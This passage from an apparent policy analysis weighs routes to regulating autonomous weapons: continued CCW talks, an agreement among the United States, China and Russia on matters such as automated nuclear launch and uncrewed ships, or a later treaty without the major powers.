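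Many supporters of a treaty are also reluctant to leave the CCW talks. Brazil said in September that the CCW offered the best path to meaningful rules, provided it did not delay indefinitely. Brazil and its allies have accepted a mandate until 2028, so they would find it awkward to abandon the group before it reports.

### Starting with the major powers

The United States, China and Russia could instead begin with an agreement among themselves, as the superpowers did on non-proliferation. It would be best to start with the automation each fears in the others, such as automated nuclear launch or armed uncrewed ships patrolling the same waters. The American and Chinese presidents have already discussed guardrails for AI. A few governments could settle the technical details in private and, if the agreement worked, offer it to others.

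Agreements between the major military powers are much better suited to reducing the danger of escalation than to protecting civilians. Two navies have an obvious interest in preventing their drones from starting a battle, but less interest in protecting people in a war that neither is fighting. The Philippines objected in September to treating autonomous weapons as a matter for "mainly" the great military powers, and countries whose citizens may become targets have good reason to want a say.

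Governments can pursue more than one route. The United States and China could agree on rules for uncrewed ships without waiting for 126 other countries, and those rules might later give the CCW something specific to adopt. A treaty without the major powers makes more sense as a second step, if the expert group has produced only another set of principles by 2028. Its supporters would lose two years by waiting, but they could use the time to find out which countries with large drone forces would join.
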